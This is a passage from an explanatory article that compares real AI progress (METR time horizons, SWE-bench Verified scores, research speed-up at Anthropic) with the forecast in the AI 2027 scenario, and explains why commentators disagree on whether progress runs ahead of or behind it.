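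4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months

and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The argument shows only that growth must eventually outpace an exponential if such an AI is ever built. It doesn't say when the curve should start to bend, and small changes in the assumed speed-up move the end date a long way. With 5% instead of 10%, the total is 80 months.

The first results fell short of the scenario. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the model's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours at the end of that year. METR did not report an 80% horizon above three hours until it added Mythos the following May. Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, compared with the scenario's 85% by the end of the month. The best score was still only 80.9% at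 the end of the year, though faulty problems in the benchmark may have made 85% unattainable.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress had run at 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would come in May 2028 at 65% and in December 2027 at 75%. So the scenario overestimated the pace of progress, while METR's long-run line underestimated it. The best forecast available in spring 2025 was a plain exponential with the steeper recent slope.

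People still disagree about how closely AI progress has followed the scenario. Naam calculates that its original curve overstates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. METR found that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Both can be right, because Naam is comparing task lengths and thezvi is comparing the speed of AI research. *AI 2027* linked the two by assuming how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it speeds up research, and that assumption could not be tested with the trend line for task length.
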